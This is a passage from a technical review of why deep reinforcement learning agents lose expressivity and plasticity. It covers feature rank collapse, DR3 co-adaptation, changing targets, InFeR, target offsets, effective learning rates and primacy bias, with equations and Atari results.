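The second argument lets the features change. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, without ReLU units or any other activation function between them:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbf{w}^\top W_\phi\,[s;a]$$

Here $[s;a]$ is the input vector and $W_\phi$ is the product of $L \ge 2$ matrices. The network can compute only linear functions of its input, but its training is nonlinear because each matrix scales the gradients that reach the others.

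Kumar and colleagues assume very small gradient steps and "balanced" weights, meaning that $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1} = W_j W_j^\top$ for neighbouring feature layers at the start. Neighbouring layers then share their singular values. They leave the output layer out of this condition because including it would force the features to have rank 1 from the beginning. Under these assumptions, the singular values of $W_\phi$ change at a rate

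$$\dot\sigma_r \propto \left(\sigma_r^2\right)^{1-1/L} g_r$$

where $g_r$ is the strength with which the loss gradient pushes the features along direction $r$. The larger a singular value already is, the faster it moves. With three feature layers and the same constant push of 1 on both, singular values of 2 and 1 grow to about 10.2 and 3.4 in one unit of time, and their ratio rises from 2 to 3.

With only two feature layers, equal pushes leave the ratio between singular values unchanged. Srank depends on their proportions, so with two layers it falls only if the large singular values receive stronger pushes. This may well happen, because the network has a single output. The gradient reaching $W_\phi$ therefore has rank 1, and once the singular directions have settled, it can push at most one singular value. This would fit the Atari networks, whose largest singular value grew out of proportion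 to the rest. But the formula also applies when the gradient pushes values down, and then the large ones shrink fastest.

Later work on linear networks makes the premise look less general. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds no reason to expect standard networks with practical initialisations to be balanced. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes learning that proceeds from the largest singular value of the data to the smallest, but gives a balanced case in which this order fails. The order also depends on the optimiser. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), plain gradient descent learns the strong patterns first, whereas spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of a newer optimiser, learns them all at once. Even under plain gradient descent, the rank of the whole network's linear map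 starts near zero and rises as the network learns weaker patterns, so learning the strongest patterns first can mean a temporarily low rank rather than a falling one. The Atari agents used Adam, which neither analysis covers.

### How the loss could compound

Nothing so far in the deep linear argument requires bootstrapping, because the same dynamics apply to any targets. To connect the rounds, Kumar and colleagues assume that the network at the end of round $k$ minimises

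$$\left\|\mathbf{w}^\top W_\phi[s;a] - \mathbf{y}_k\right\|^2 + \lambda_k\,\mathrm{srank}_\delta(W_\phi), \qquad \lambda_k > 0$$

The paper does not derive the second term. It uses srank as a simplification and states that the true form of gradient descent's implicit bias is unknown.

We first consider an agent that receives no reward, never leaves its current state and does not discount. Its targets are its own previous estimates. Copying the old weights gives zero error and leaves the srank unchanged, so the minimiser's srank can't be higher than before. Any error in the minimiser must be offset by at least as large a drop in the rank penalty. The next round then starts from the lower srank, and nothing in the targets restores the lost directions.

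In the general case, the reward and the transitions change the targets and may make them harder to represent. Kumar and colleagues assume closure, which means that the same network can represent the Bellman target exactly, with some setting of its weights. They let $c_j$ be the largest increase in srank that representing the new target could require in round $j$. (This $c_j$ has nothing to do with the penalty weight $c$ above.) Let $r_k$ be the srank of the features after round $k$, and let $e_j$ be the size of the fitting error, $\mathbf{Q}_j - \mathbf{y}_j$, in round $j$. The bound is then

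$$r_k \le r_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(c_j - \frac{e_j}{\lambda_j}\right)$$

The objective squares the fitting error, but the bound does not. Suppose srank starts at 100 and the error term $e_j/\lambda_j$ is 3 in each round. If $c_j$ is 2, srank is at most 90 after ten rounds. If $c_j$ is 5, the bound rises to 120, which does not imply that srank falls.

Kumar and colleagues concede that their assumptions do not determine the sign of $c_j$ in general. They tried to estimate it on Seaquest, leaving out the reward. In one pair of runs, the transitions mostly lowered the srank of the target features, and in another pair they changed it little or raised it.

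The theorem gives a definite prediction only near the fixed point, where the Bellman update hardly changes the value function, so the new targets almost equal the old estimates, as in the copying case. If the difference is small enough, $c_k$ is zero and srank must fall by at least $e_k/\lambda_k$. This fits the observation that the Atari collapse tended to begin near the agent's best score. However, the guarantee covers only one round, since the next update may carry the network out of the region where the theorem applies. The guaranteed fall also goes to zero as the fitting error does. In a small experiment with a deep linear network, drops in srank coincided with growing distance from the fixed point, which at least shows that the pattern can occur.

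The conclusion depends mostly on the assumed rank penalty, which, taken literally, would also predict low rank without bootstrapping. A network with a single output and any non-zero output weights $\mathbf{w}$ can represent any one linear value function $\mathbf{v}^\top[s;a]$ with features of rank 1, by setting $W_\phi = \mathbf{w}\mathbf{v}^\top/\|\mathbf{w}\|^2$. Minimizing the objective would therefore give rank 1 with no error in the first round, for any target the network can represent, bootstrapped or not. The paper adds unspecified constraints from gradient descent, and these would have to explain why the fall in rank is gradual and why regression to true values does not cause it. Closure is also a strong assumption, since it requires every new target to be linear in the input unless each state-action pair has its own input unit, but relaxing it would not fix the problem with the rank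 penalty.

Deep linear networks also lack ReLU units. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* proves that bootstrapping can build useful features in networks that have them. The proof covers problems in which rewards and transitions depend on hidden quadratic functions of the observation. The agent has a separate critic for each stage of an episode and takes one gradient step before each target refresh. Even an imperfect critic for a later stage can provide useful targets for an earlier stage that has no reward of its own. Updating the features together with the last layer also predicts the targets better than updating the last layer alone. This disproves the general claim that bootstrapped targets can only simplify what a network has learned. However, the agent collects fresh episodes for every update, so the proof does not rule out a collapse after long training on the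 same data.

### Noise and feature co-adaptation

In *DR3*, Kumar and colleagues derived a preference for some solutions over others from the noise in training, instead of assuming one. Many settings of a large network's weights can fit the training targets. At each of these settings the average gradient of the loss is zero, but noise keeps moving the weights, and nothing pulls them back along directions that leave the fit unchanged. Earlier work on supervised learning had shown that training settles only where a second function, the implicit regulariser, is stationary along those directions. With noisy labels, this function is the sum of the squared gradient norms of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, so training favours networks whose outputs change little when the weights change slightly.

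For TD learning, under the simplest noise model, they obtain

$$R_{\mathrm{TD}}(\theta) = \sum_i \|\nabla Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\|^2 - \gamma\,\nabla Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)^\top \nabla Q_\theta(s'_i,a'_i)$$

The first term is the supervised one. The second exists only because the target contains an estimate for the next state-action pair. The second term has a minus sign, so a larger dot product between the gradients at successive pairs lowers $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$. The gradient of $Q$ with respect to the last layer's weights is the feature vector, so for those weights the dot product is $\phi(s,a)^\top\phi(s',a')$. Growth in this product is called feature co-adaptation.

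The derivation also suggests why it matters whether the next action appears in the data. Suppose the gradient at one pair has length 1, the gradient at the next pair has length $m$ in the same direction, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the next pair appears only in the target, the two terms add up to $1 - 0.99m$, which keeps falling as $m$ grows. If the data contain both pairs and each leads to the other, the total is $1 + m^2 - 1.98m$, which is always positive because the first term now penalises the lengths of both gradients. This reasoning is informal because training does not simply minimise $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$. The full formula treats the next pair's gradient as a constant when differentiating.

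To test the idea, Kumar and colleagues trained networks offline on 1 per cent of the recorded data from two Atari games. They compared three kinds of bootstrapping with regression on Monte Carlo returns. Offline SARSA used the next action recorded in the data, a second method averaged over the actions the data-collecting policy might have taken, and Q-learning used the highest-valued action. The dot products levelled off under regression and offline SARSA but kept growing under the other two. Offline SARSA and the averaging method estimate the same value function, so the difference comes from the use of actions absent from the data. A gridworld experiment with 256 transitions gave the same ordering. The average value estimates stayed fairly stable while the dot products grew, so the growth was not simply value divergence, although the averaging method did eventually produce incorrect values.

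They also started DQN and CQL from a network that already played well and had small dot products. Further training raised the dot products and quickly damaged the policy, while the training loss stayed generally small. On the game Asterix, CQL's score fell from 5,000 to about 2,000 in 100 iterations. The agents could still fit their targets, so this failure differs from the rising TD error in the 2020 account. Refreshing the target network much less often increased co-adaptation in the gridworld, which is hard to explain because a slower target might seem likely to reduce it.

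To explain why co-adaptation would do harm, Kumar and colleagues prove that linear TD learning on fixed features fails to converge if

$$\sum_{\mathcal D} \phi(s,a)^\top\phi(s',a') \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{\mathcal D}\|\phi(s,a)\|^2$$

Even when the features point in similar directions, this condition can hold at $\gamma = 0.99$ only if the squared lengths of the next pairs' features add up to at least 2 per cent more than those of the current pairs. Offline SARSA therefore cannot meet it when the next pairs are the same as the current pairs in a different order, because the two sums are then equal.

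In the Atari experiments, the cosine similarity between successive features, which ignores their length, did not indicate when performance would fall. It was already close to 1, so further growth in the dot products must have come mainly from longer feature vectors. On Hopper, the cosine similarity fell during training while the dot products rose. The co-adaptation measured in *DR3* is therefore hard to separate from growth in feature size, which can also inflate the value estimates.

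The theorem describes only which solutions are stable once the TD error on the data is zero, and it assumes a particular relation between the noise and the network's gradients. For a model that is linear in its weights, $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$ is constant, so it has no effect. The same is true of infinitely wide networks, because the dot products between gradients are the entries of the kernel that St-Arnaud and colleagues prove to be constant. Co-adaptation therefore requires a network of finite width and cannot occur in the setting of the 2020 kernel argument.

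### The DR3 penalty

The penalty adds the dot products back to the loss with the opposite sign:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{alg}} + c_0 \sum_i \phi(s_i,a_i)^\top \phi(s'_i,a'_i)$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{alg}}$ is the loss of the underlying offline algorithm, and $c_0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kumar and colleagues tested the penalty with CQL and REM on 17 Atari games. The table gives normalised scores averaged over a long training run, so an agent that learns well and then deteriorates scores lower than one that stays good. The first two datasets are random samples of an online agent's experience. The third holds the first 10 per cent of that experience, when the agent was still playing badly.

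| Data | CQL | CQL with penalty | REM | REM with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sample | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| 5% sample | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10% | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

The gains were larger on some difficult maze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal. After 3 million gradient steps, nine times the usual training, CQL scored 16 on one medium-sized maze without the penalty and 71 with it. On the two largest mazes it scored almost zero without the penalty, and 26 and 28 with it. With the penalty, the score of the Asterix agent that had started from a good policy fell only to about 4,300. Atari scores still declined from their peak, but more slowly.

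These results are good evidence that reducing the dot products helps offline agents, but weaker evidence for the theory behind the penalty. A second version of the penalty, derived from a different noise model, performed about as well on four of five games, so the results do not show which noise model is right. The network can also lower a positive dot product just by making its features smaller, which may directly limit the value estimates.

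*DR3* changes the 2020 account in two ways. First, bootstrapping alone is no longer a sufficient cause, because targets built from recorded actions caused no co-adaptation. The earlier controls could not have revealed this, since their bootstrapped evaluation of a fixed policy on Atari also averaged over actions that might be missing from the data. Second, low rank may be a symptom of co-adaptation. If successive features grow along a shared direction, the largest singular value grows with them, and srank falls even when the other patterns keep their strength. But features can also co-adapt while srank is high, as REM's did before the penalty lowered its srank.

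Newer theory supports part of this account. In *Less is More*, Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) derive a similar cross term without assumptions about the optimiser or its noise. They split the mean squared TD error into the error's squared mean and its variance, then analyse how the variance changes when the features of the current and next pairs shift slightly. To a first approximation, the variance contains a sensitivity term for each estimate, minus a term for how the two sensitivities vary together. Reducing the variance can therefore increase the coupling between successive pairs, much as in *DR3*.

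With the extra term for the next pair, the variance for equal shifts is proportional to $(1 - 0.99m)^2$ if the two sensitivities are perfectly correlated and have sizes 1 and $m$. This is smallest when $m$ is about 1.01, so the full expression favours matched sensitivities, without the unlimited growth that the simpler *DR3* expression allows. In practice the next estimate comes from the frozen target network, so the extra term cannot directly restrain the current weights. Qiao and colleagues found that a larger coupling term went with worse scores in offline training. Their remedy groups transitions with similar gradients, draws each batch from one group and penalises the remaining coupling. It improved returns by more than 30 per cent on several benchmarks, but they did not test whether the coupling lowers rank.

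*Adaptive Regularization of Representation Rank as an Implicit Constraint of Bellman Equation* (2024) argues against penalising the similarity of successive features without limit, because an overly complex representation can also slow learning. It derives an upper bound on their cosine similarity from the Bellman equation and penalises similarity only above that bound. It describes *DR3* as a method that maximises rank, which doesn't fit the REM result. But the bound does imply that some similarity between successive features is legitimate, since successive states often have similar values.

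## The case that changing targets reduce the ability to learn

Kumar and colleagues trace the loss of expressivity to the way an agent computes its targets. In 2022, Lyle and colleagues proposed instead that it occurs because the targets keep changing. An agent has to revise its value estimates whenever it finds a new source of reward, improves its policy or refreshes its target network, so its network fits a long series of different functions in one training run. Lyle and colleagues hypothesised that fitting this series leaves the weights a worse starting point for later fits. If they are right, bootstrapping reduces expressivity partly because it keeps changing the targets, and other series of dissimilar targets should have a similar effect.

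One proposed explanation for the reduced ability to learn is compression. Training tends to give similar features to inputs with similar labels, but two states that have the same value now may have very different values once the agent discovers a reward near one of them. The network must then learn to distinguish states to which it has given similar features.

### Thirty targets in a row

Lyle and colleagues first tested the idea without reinforcement learning. They used a small network with random weights to assign a number to each of 1,000 handwritten digit images from the MNIST dataset, then trained a second network for a few thousand steps to reproduce those numbers. Next they gave the first network new random weights, which changed the numbers, and continued training the second network from where it had stopped. They did this for 30 targets. The images stayed the same throughout, and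 no target was harder than another on average. The second network began the first round with fresh weights, so that round serves as a baseline for the rest.

In small networks, the error at the end of each round grew from one round to the next. Making the networks wider or deeper slowed this growth. The largest, with around a million parameters for 1,000 images, improved over the rounds, which is known as positive transfer.

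The researchers tried two other kinds of target. In the first, they multiplied the random network's output by 1,000 and took the sine, so that similar images no longer had similar labels and the network had to memorise the labels. The smaller networks declined here too. In the second, the label recorded whether the digit was below a threshold that rose by one each round. The evidence from this version is weaker because the first round, in which every label is zero, is easier than the later rounds, which require the network to tell digits apart.

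These experiments show that changing targets can make a network worse at learning even when the network doesn't help compute them. They don't show that this happens in agents, because successive targets in the main experiment are unrelated random functions, whereas an agent's successive value functions usually resemble each other. The largest networks also improved, so the result for an agent depends on how large its network is relative to the difficulty of its task, which is hard to know in advance.

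### Random targets for Atari agents

Lyle and colleagues therefore tested three agents on five Atari games: DQN, Rainbow and QR-DQN, which predicts many points of the distribution of returns instead of only the average. They ran each agent five times, saved a copy of the network every million frames up to 50 million, and measured each copy's target-fitting error on ten random targets. On average, later copies were modestly worse at fitting the targets in most of the games. Each test is listed as 50,000 steps in the main text but 10,000 in the appendix, and this difference could affect the size of the measured decline.

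The test also favours fresh networks. A random network's outputs lie close to zero, whereas an agent's value estimates usually drift away from zero as it learns to collect reward, so a trained network starts further from the targets. A later paper from the group, *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), removed this advantage by adding the network's current mean prediction to every target. Some of the modest decline in the 2022 test may simply reflect trained networks having to unlearn their mean prediction.

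Feature rank behaved differently from target-fitting error. In the main comparison, it fell consistently only in games with sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent can play for a long time without scoring. In games with frequent rewards, agents got worse at fitting random targets, but their rank didn't fall consistently and often rose early in training. Over all 57 games in the Atari benchmark, however, Rainbow's rank declined in most games after the first 10 million frames, even though an improving agent presumably sees more varied states. A network can evidently become harder to train without losing rank, so the extreme rank collapse in sparse-reward games needs a separate explanation.

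### Why features collapse without reward

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, had already derived such a collapse in an idealised model. The policy is fixed, and every state has its own freely adjustable row of features in the matrix $\Phi$. The values are $\Phi\mathbf{w}$. Gradient descent on half the squared TD error, in very small steps and with the target held constant, changes the features at the rate

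$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \alpha\,(\mathbf{R} + \gamma P^\pi \Phi\mathbf{w} - \Phi\mathbf{w})\,\mathbf{w}^\top$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The bracket is the TD error in each state, and the factor $\mathbf{w}^\top$ distributes it over the features in proportion to their output weights.

Now suppose that the network has $M$ output heads, which all predict the same value function from the same features. Each head $m$ has its own weights $\mathbf{w}^m$, drawn at random with mean 0 and variance 1 and then never trained. Set $\alpha = 1/M$ and let the reward be zero everywhere. Adding up the heads' updates gives

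$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P^\pi)\,\Phi\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{w}^m(\mathbf{w}^m)^\top\right)$$

As the number of heads grows, the average in the last bracket approaches the identity matrix, because the weights are independent and each has variance 1. This leaves a linear equation with a simple solution:

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P^\pi)\,\Phi, \qquad \Phi_t = e^{-t(I-\gamma P^\pi)}\,\Phi_0$$

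If a pattern across the states is an eigenvector of the transition matrix $P^\pi$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, its strength in the features shrinks as $e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda)t}$. Every pattern decays to zero because the eigenvalues of a transition matrix have magnitude at most 1 and $\gamma$ is below 1. The patterns with $\lambda$ closest to 1 last longest.

Suppose an agent in a two-state chain stays where it is with probability 0.75 and moves to the other state with probability 0.25. The pattern $(1,1)$, which is equal in both states, has eigenvalue 1, and the pattern $(1,-1)$, which differs between them, has eigenvalue 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.99$, they decay at rates 0.01 and 0.505, respectively. If the first state starts with features $(1,1)$ and the second with $(1,-1)$, each pattern starts with a scaled singular value of 1.

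| Time | Shared pattern | Distinguishing pattern | Feature rank | srank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.006 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.007 | almost 0 | 0 | 1 |

By time 10, the last layer needs weights about 150 times larger than at the start to give the two states different values. By time 500, both patterns are below the cutoff of 0.01. If the agent finally finds a reward, plain gradient descent on the last layer responds slowly because each output weight's gradient is proportional to the feature it multiplies.

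The model depends heavily on its heads being fixed. When enough heads point in different directions, every head outputs zero only if the features are all zero. A single head that learns can also output zero by shrinking its own weights. Those weights multiply the update to the features, so the features then stop changing and keep their rank. Lyle and Rowland point this out. They also simulated a gridworld with 10 features and 20 heads, and found that the prediction failed when the heads' weights were trainable. The feature they plotted first resembled a smooth pattern, as the theory predicts, but later converged to the pattern with the most negative eigenvalue, which is far from smooth.

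Real agents also take finite steps, and most have few heads for each action. The closest match is QR-DQN, which has many independently initialised heads that all predict zero when there is no reward, and it collapsed most dramatically of the agents on Montezuma's Revenge. ReLU units could make the problem worse, since a feature that drifts close to zero may then have a negative input on every state and get stuck at zero.

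This derivation doesn't need changing targets or bootstrapping. The correct values are zero throughout, and the damage occurs because the network has nothing else to represent. If the heads in the example regressed directly on the true value of zero, both patterns would decay at rate 1 and fall below the cutoff at about time 4.6. Bootstrapping slows the decay and makes it uneven, which is why srank falls as well as feature rank.

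A reward shared by all the heads does not prevent the features from collapsing in this model. With a different scaling of the weights, which keeps the reward term from averaging out, the features converge to the true value function multiplied by a random vector. Their rank is 1 because all the heads learn the same value function. But if each head learns the values of its own random reward function, the features do not collapse. Lyle and Rowland added such heads to Double DQN, a version of DQN designed to reduce overestimated values. The agent performed well on Montezuma's Revenge and on a version of Pong without negative rewards, but it was unstable on Seaquest.

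### Initial Feature Regularization

Random rewards give the features something to represent, but they can interfere with learning the real task. Lyle and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses the network's own starting point instead. Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR) adds $k$ linear heads $g_i$ on top of the features and stores a copy of the initial weights $\theta_0$. It then penalises the difference between each head's current output and a scaled-up version of its initial output:

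$$L_{\mathrm{InFeR}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(g_i(x;\theta) - \beta\,g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2\right]$$

The main experiments use 10 heads, a penalty weight of 0.1 in the total loss, and $\beta = 100$, so an initial output of 0.02 becomes a target of 2. To reach that target, the network must preserve the pattern that produced the initial output and strengthen it, in the features or in the head. On the MNIST task, InFeR greatly reduced the rise in error over successive targets.

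The most striking result was in Montezuma's Revenge, where Double DQN, which explores only by taking an occasional random action, never earned any reward. With InFeR, it overtook ordinary Rainbow in the last 40 million of 200 million frames. Rainbow also improved greatly with InFeR. Lyle and colleagues conclude that agents fail in such games partly because of poor representations, not only poor exploration. I think this is plausible, but we can't tell from the scores whether InFeR helped by improving representations or exploration. When all of an agent's value estimates are near zero, a small change in the shared features can change which action it prefers, so InFeR may also have changed what the agent explored.

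Across all 57 games, InFeR improved Rainbow overall, mostly in games where Rainbow scored well below humans. Learning was slower with InFeR in some other games, including Asteroids and James Bond. InFeR improved Double DQN only slightly on average. It raised feature rank in most games. In Tennis, Solaris and Private Eye, Rainbow did not learn consistently with or without InFeR.

One of two follow-up tests on why InFeR works indicates that it must act through its effect on the earlier layers, not just by giving the last layer random features to draw on. The researchers attached the outputs of a random network to Rainbow's learned features and trained the last layer on both. The agent scored about the same as ordinary Rainbow, so access to random features isn't enough to explain InFeR's benefit.

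The other test used the games in which InFeR had hurt performance. If the penalty uses up part of a limited representation, a larger last hidden layer should reduce the harm. When the layer's width was doubled, the gap between the agents with and without InFeR shrank, disappeared or reversed. This fits the paper's conclusion that InFeR restricts how far the whole network can drift. It also suggests that, in some games, the original network was too small to satisfy the penalty and still fit the value function. Neither test shows whether InFeR helps by preserving the ability to fit new targets or by restraining learning in some other useful way.

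### No single symptom explains the loss

The 2022 experiments measured a decline but didn't identify its cause inside the networks. In the 2023 study, Lyle and colleagues tested several possible causes in very simple environments. The agent sees an image and earns a reward of 1 for choosing the action that matches the image's class. In two of the three versions, the next image doesn't depend on the action, so the targets change only because the policy and the target network do. Every 5,000 steps, they copied the network and gave the copy 2,000 steps to fit each of ten random functions.

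They trained 128 DQN agents and compared their plasticity with four measurements: weight size, the rank of the weight matrices, feature rank and feature sparsity. Each measurement correlated positively with plasticity in some settings and negatively in others. Larger weights, for example, were associated with more plasticity loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and with slightly less on MNIST. The correlations were also weak. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, by a different group, similarly found that none of the earlier explanations, including dormant units and falling rank, was sufficient in every setting.

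A quantity can cause plasticity loss even if its correlation with that loss changes sign, although Lyle and colleagues infer otherwise. For example, if all of a network's units get stuck, they pass back no gradient and the weights stop growing. The most damaged networks may then have smaller weights than moderately damaged ones, even if growing weights did some of the damage. Lyle and colleagues made this point themselves a year later. The sign changes do show that none of the four measurements is a reliable proxy for the ability to learn, and they are evidence against any theory in which low rank alone explains plasticity loss.

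The learning curves showed that networks saved later in training reduced their error on the new functions more slowly but did not level off at a higher error. Gradient descent was therefore slow rather than stuck, and training longer on the new functions would have made the loss of expressivity look smaller.

Slow progress could come from the shape of the loss landscape, which is how the loss changes with the weights. Where the loss curves sharply, gradient descent needs small steps to remain stable. To see whether training makes the landscape worse, the researchers compared gradient descent on a changing task with a random walk that started from the same weights and took steps of the same length. Sharpness increased in both cases, but its largest values grew much faster under gradient descent. Only gradient descent produced conflicting gradients, where reducing the error on one image increased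 it on another. Moving away from a carefully chosen initialisation therefore cannot account for all of the change.

Another cause lay in the optimiser. Adam, which many agents use, computes its step from two running averages:

$$u_t = \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\hat m_t$ averages recent gradients, $\hat v_t$ averages their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With the usual settings, $\hat m_t$ adapts much faster than $\hat v_t$. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 0.001 and jumps to 1 when the targets change. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the first step after the jump is about 3 times the normal size, and the tenth is about 6.5 times. In a network trained to memorise new random labels for the MNIST images, these oversized steps left most ReLU units stuck. A larger $\epsilon$ and a faster-adapting $\hat v_t$ prevented this. DQN already uses an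 unusually large $\epsilon$, so such an extreme failure may be rare in well-tuned agents.

Larger networks lost less plasticity, but even the widest that fitted on one graphics processor still lost some. The most effective changes were those the researchers expected to smooth the loss landscape. One of these, layer normalisation, rescales the values in a layer to have mean 0 and variance 1. It also improved Double DQN's scores over the 57 Atari games, although the researchers acknowledge that the improvement may have another cause.

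### Large offsets and abrupt changes

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, returned to the image task and found a problem that the earlier work had missed. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that always chooses correctly earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100. One wrong choice loses it a single reward, so the wrong actions are worth 99. Only the difference of 1 helps the agent choose, since the other 99 is common to all actions. The agent's value estimates start near zero, and this common part grows during training. The researchers argue that this growth, rather than change as such, caused the loss of plasticity in the 2023 experiments.

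A high discount factor also makes the agent rely more on bootstrapping, so the researchers used supervised regression to separate the effect of bootstrapping from that of a large target mean. They trained networks on random targets with a fixed offset of 0, 8, 16 or 32, and then on new random targets. The first-stage targets did not change and involved no bootstrapping, but networks trained with a larger first offset still did worse in the second stage, whether the new targets kept the offset or had none. Layer normalisation reduced the effect but did not remove it. Targets with a large spread around zero did not cause the same damage, so the problem is the mean of the targets and not their size in general.

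To produce a constant of 100, the networks learned a component of their features that was nearly the same for every image, although they could have simply adjusted the bias of the output layer. Without layer normalisation, the largest singular value of the feature matrix was around $10^3$ for targets centred on zero and around $10^8$ for targets centred on 100. All the other patterns in the features were tiny by comparison, so gradient descent learned them slowly.

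A rising average value estimate could therefore explain why srank fell in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, where the largest singular value grew out of proportion to the rest. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) extend the idea to value divergence in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*. They treat divergence as one possible cause of severe plasticity loss because it produces very large targets.

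If large outputs cause the loss of plasticity, an agent that can represent a value of 100 without large outputs should keep its plasticity. Lyle and colleagues tested this by turning value prediction into classification. The network assigns probabilities to a grid of possible values, so a target of 99.3 becomes a probability of 0.7 on 99 and 0.3 on 100. The agent still bootstraps and its targets still change, but the method appeared to eliminate the loss of plasticity at $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 0$, where there is no large offset, the same method did badly because the network's predictions became so confident that new targets made the training loss spike. Mixing a little uniform probability into the targets reduced that problem.

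Large offsets can't explain the 2022 MNIST results, because each new target came from the same distribution. The second factor in the 2024 study is a more likely explanation. The researchers trained networks to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images and replaced between 1 and 100 per cent of the labels at a time, keeping the total number of replacements the same. Replacing 1 per cent at a time did little harm, while replacing 10 per cent or more led to a rapid decline. Agents may be closer to the low end of this range than the 2022 experiment was, since one refresh of the target network usually changes the targets only partly.

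The damage from an abrupt change in targets occurs in the first few hundred steps. After the labels change, the network's predictions are confident but wrong, and the quickest way to reduce the loss is to make them less confident. Training does this largely by shrinking the network's features, which lowers the inputs to many ReLU units on every image at once. Adam's oversized steps then push the inputs to some units permanently below zero. In a small network, resetting Adam's running averages when the labels changed left about half as many units stuck. Part of this account applies only to classification, because a value network trained on squared error has no confidence to reduce.

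Units can also fail in the opposite way, when their inputs become positive on every image, which makes them linear. In deep networks with skip connections, the rise in loss tracked the number of these linearised units more closely than the number of stuck units. This could explain why counts of inactive units predicted so little in 2023.

Growing weights also reduce a network's ability to learn, in a way that depends on the architecture. Without normalisation layers, larger weights tend to make the loss landscape sharper and training less stable. Normalisation layers make the output independent of the overall size of the weights, so an update of a given size changes the output less as the weights grow. Combining layer normalisation with a penalty on the size of the weights almost eliminated plasticity loss in the classification tasks.

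The same combination of layer normalisation and a weight penalty did not work in Atari agents. Layer normalisation gave modest gains, but the weight penalty interfered with learning unless it was very small. In Seaquest, the agent's weights grew slowly and stayed several orders of magnitude below the level that caused problems in classification. Weight growth is therefore unlikely to be the main problem in ordinary training on a single Atari game, at least for this agent.

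Lyle and colleagues call these mechanisms independent in the narrow sense that, in some learning problem, one can still cause plasticity loss after the other is completely removed. The mechanisms can still influence each other, and large offsets can worsen both weight growth and shifts in the inputs to units. In each of the networks that lost plasticity, the matrix of dot products between the gradients for different inputs was nearly low-rank, so an update for one input strongly affected the predictions for many others. Measuring this structure can confirm that a network has lost plasticity without showing which mechanism caused the loss.

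### The effective learning rate

Later in 2024, the group examined the link between growing weights and slower learning more closely in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues). In a network with normalisation layers, doubling the weights halves the effect of an Adam step of the same size, and with plain gradient descent it cuts the effect to a quarter. The step size adjusted for the size of the weights is called the effective learning rate. The paper's method, Normalize-and-Project, holds this rate constant by adding layer normalisation and regularly rescaling each layer's weights to their initial size.

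Rainbow often scored worse on Atari with a constant effective learning rate than with weights that were free to grow, which suggests that declining plasticity is not simply harmful. When the learning rate was also deliberately lowered from $6.25 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$, the agent did better than all the other versions compared over 57 games. Some parts of a value function apparently require small steps, which growing weights had been providing by accident. It may therefore be appropriate for a network to respond less and less to new targets within a single game.

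The results were different when the agent had to learn ten games in turn, for 20 million frames each, and then repeat the sequence. Ordinary Rainbow performed poorly the second time through. An agent that used Normalize-and-Project, and reset its optimiser and learning rate at each change of game, learned about as well as a freshly initialised network. This is strong evidence about continual learning but weaker evidence about why an agent might stall on a single task, because changes between games are much larger than the changes in value estimates within one game.

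In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) tried raising the effective learning rate again after it had fallen, to help the network overwrite old features. With one update per four environment steps, repeated increases gave Rainbow about the same final score as a single gradual decrease. At a higher replay ratio, the increases improved DQN in several games but made it unstable in others, including Seaquest. Stopping the increases after 40 million frames produced large and consistent gains in both agents.

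The 2025 paper also separates two failures that researchers often describe with the same word. In the first, a network cannot reduce its error on new training data, which is what the group's experiments from 2022 to 2024 mostly measured. In the second, the network fits the new data well but generalises badly from them because of what it learned earlier. Restoring the ability to fit new targets would not necessarily fix the second problem.

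## The case that agents overfit their earliest data

Poor generalisation may begin with an agent's earliest data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) attribute much of the trouble with heavily trained agents to this data. In their view, an agent overfits its first experiences, collected when it hardly knows how to behave. It then keeps behaving badly and collects poor data, which makes the overfitted solution even harder to escape. They call this the primacy bias, after the human tendency to give too much weight to the first items in a sequence, and conjecture that lost expressivity makes it worse.

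### Why old experience gets more training

Experience replay favours old transitions because they have been in the buffer longest. Suppose an agent stores one transition per step and keeps them all. At every step it also draws $\beta$ transitions at random for training, where $\beta$ is the replay ratio times the batch size. At step $t$, each stored transition can expect $\beta/t$ draws. Over $N$ steps, a transition that arrived at step $i$ therefore collects about

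$$\beta\sum_{t=i}^{N}\frac{1}{t} \approx \beta\ln\frac{N}{i}$$

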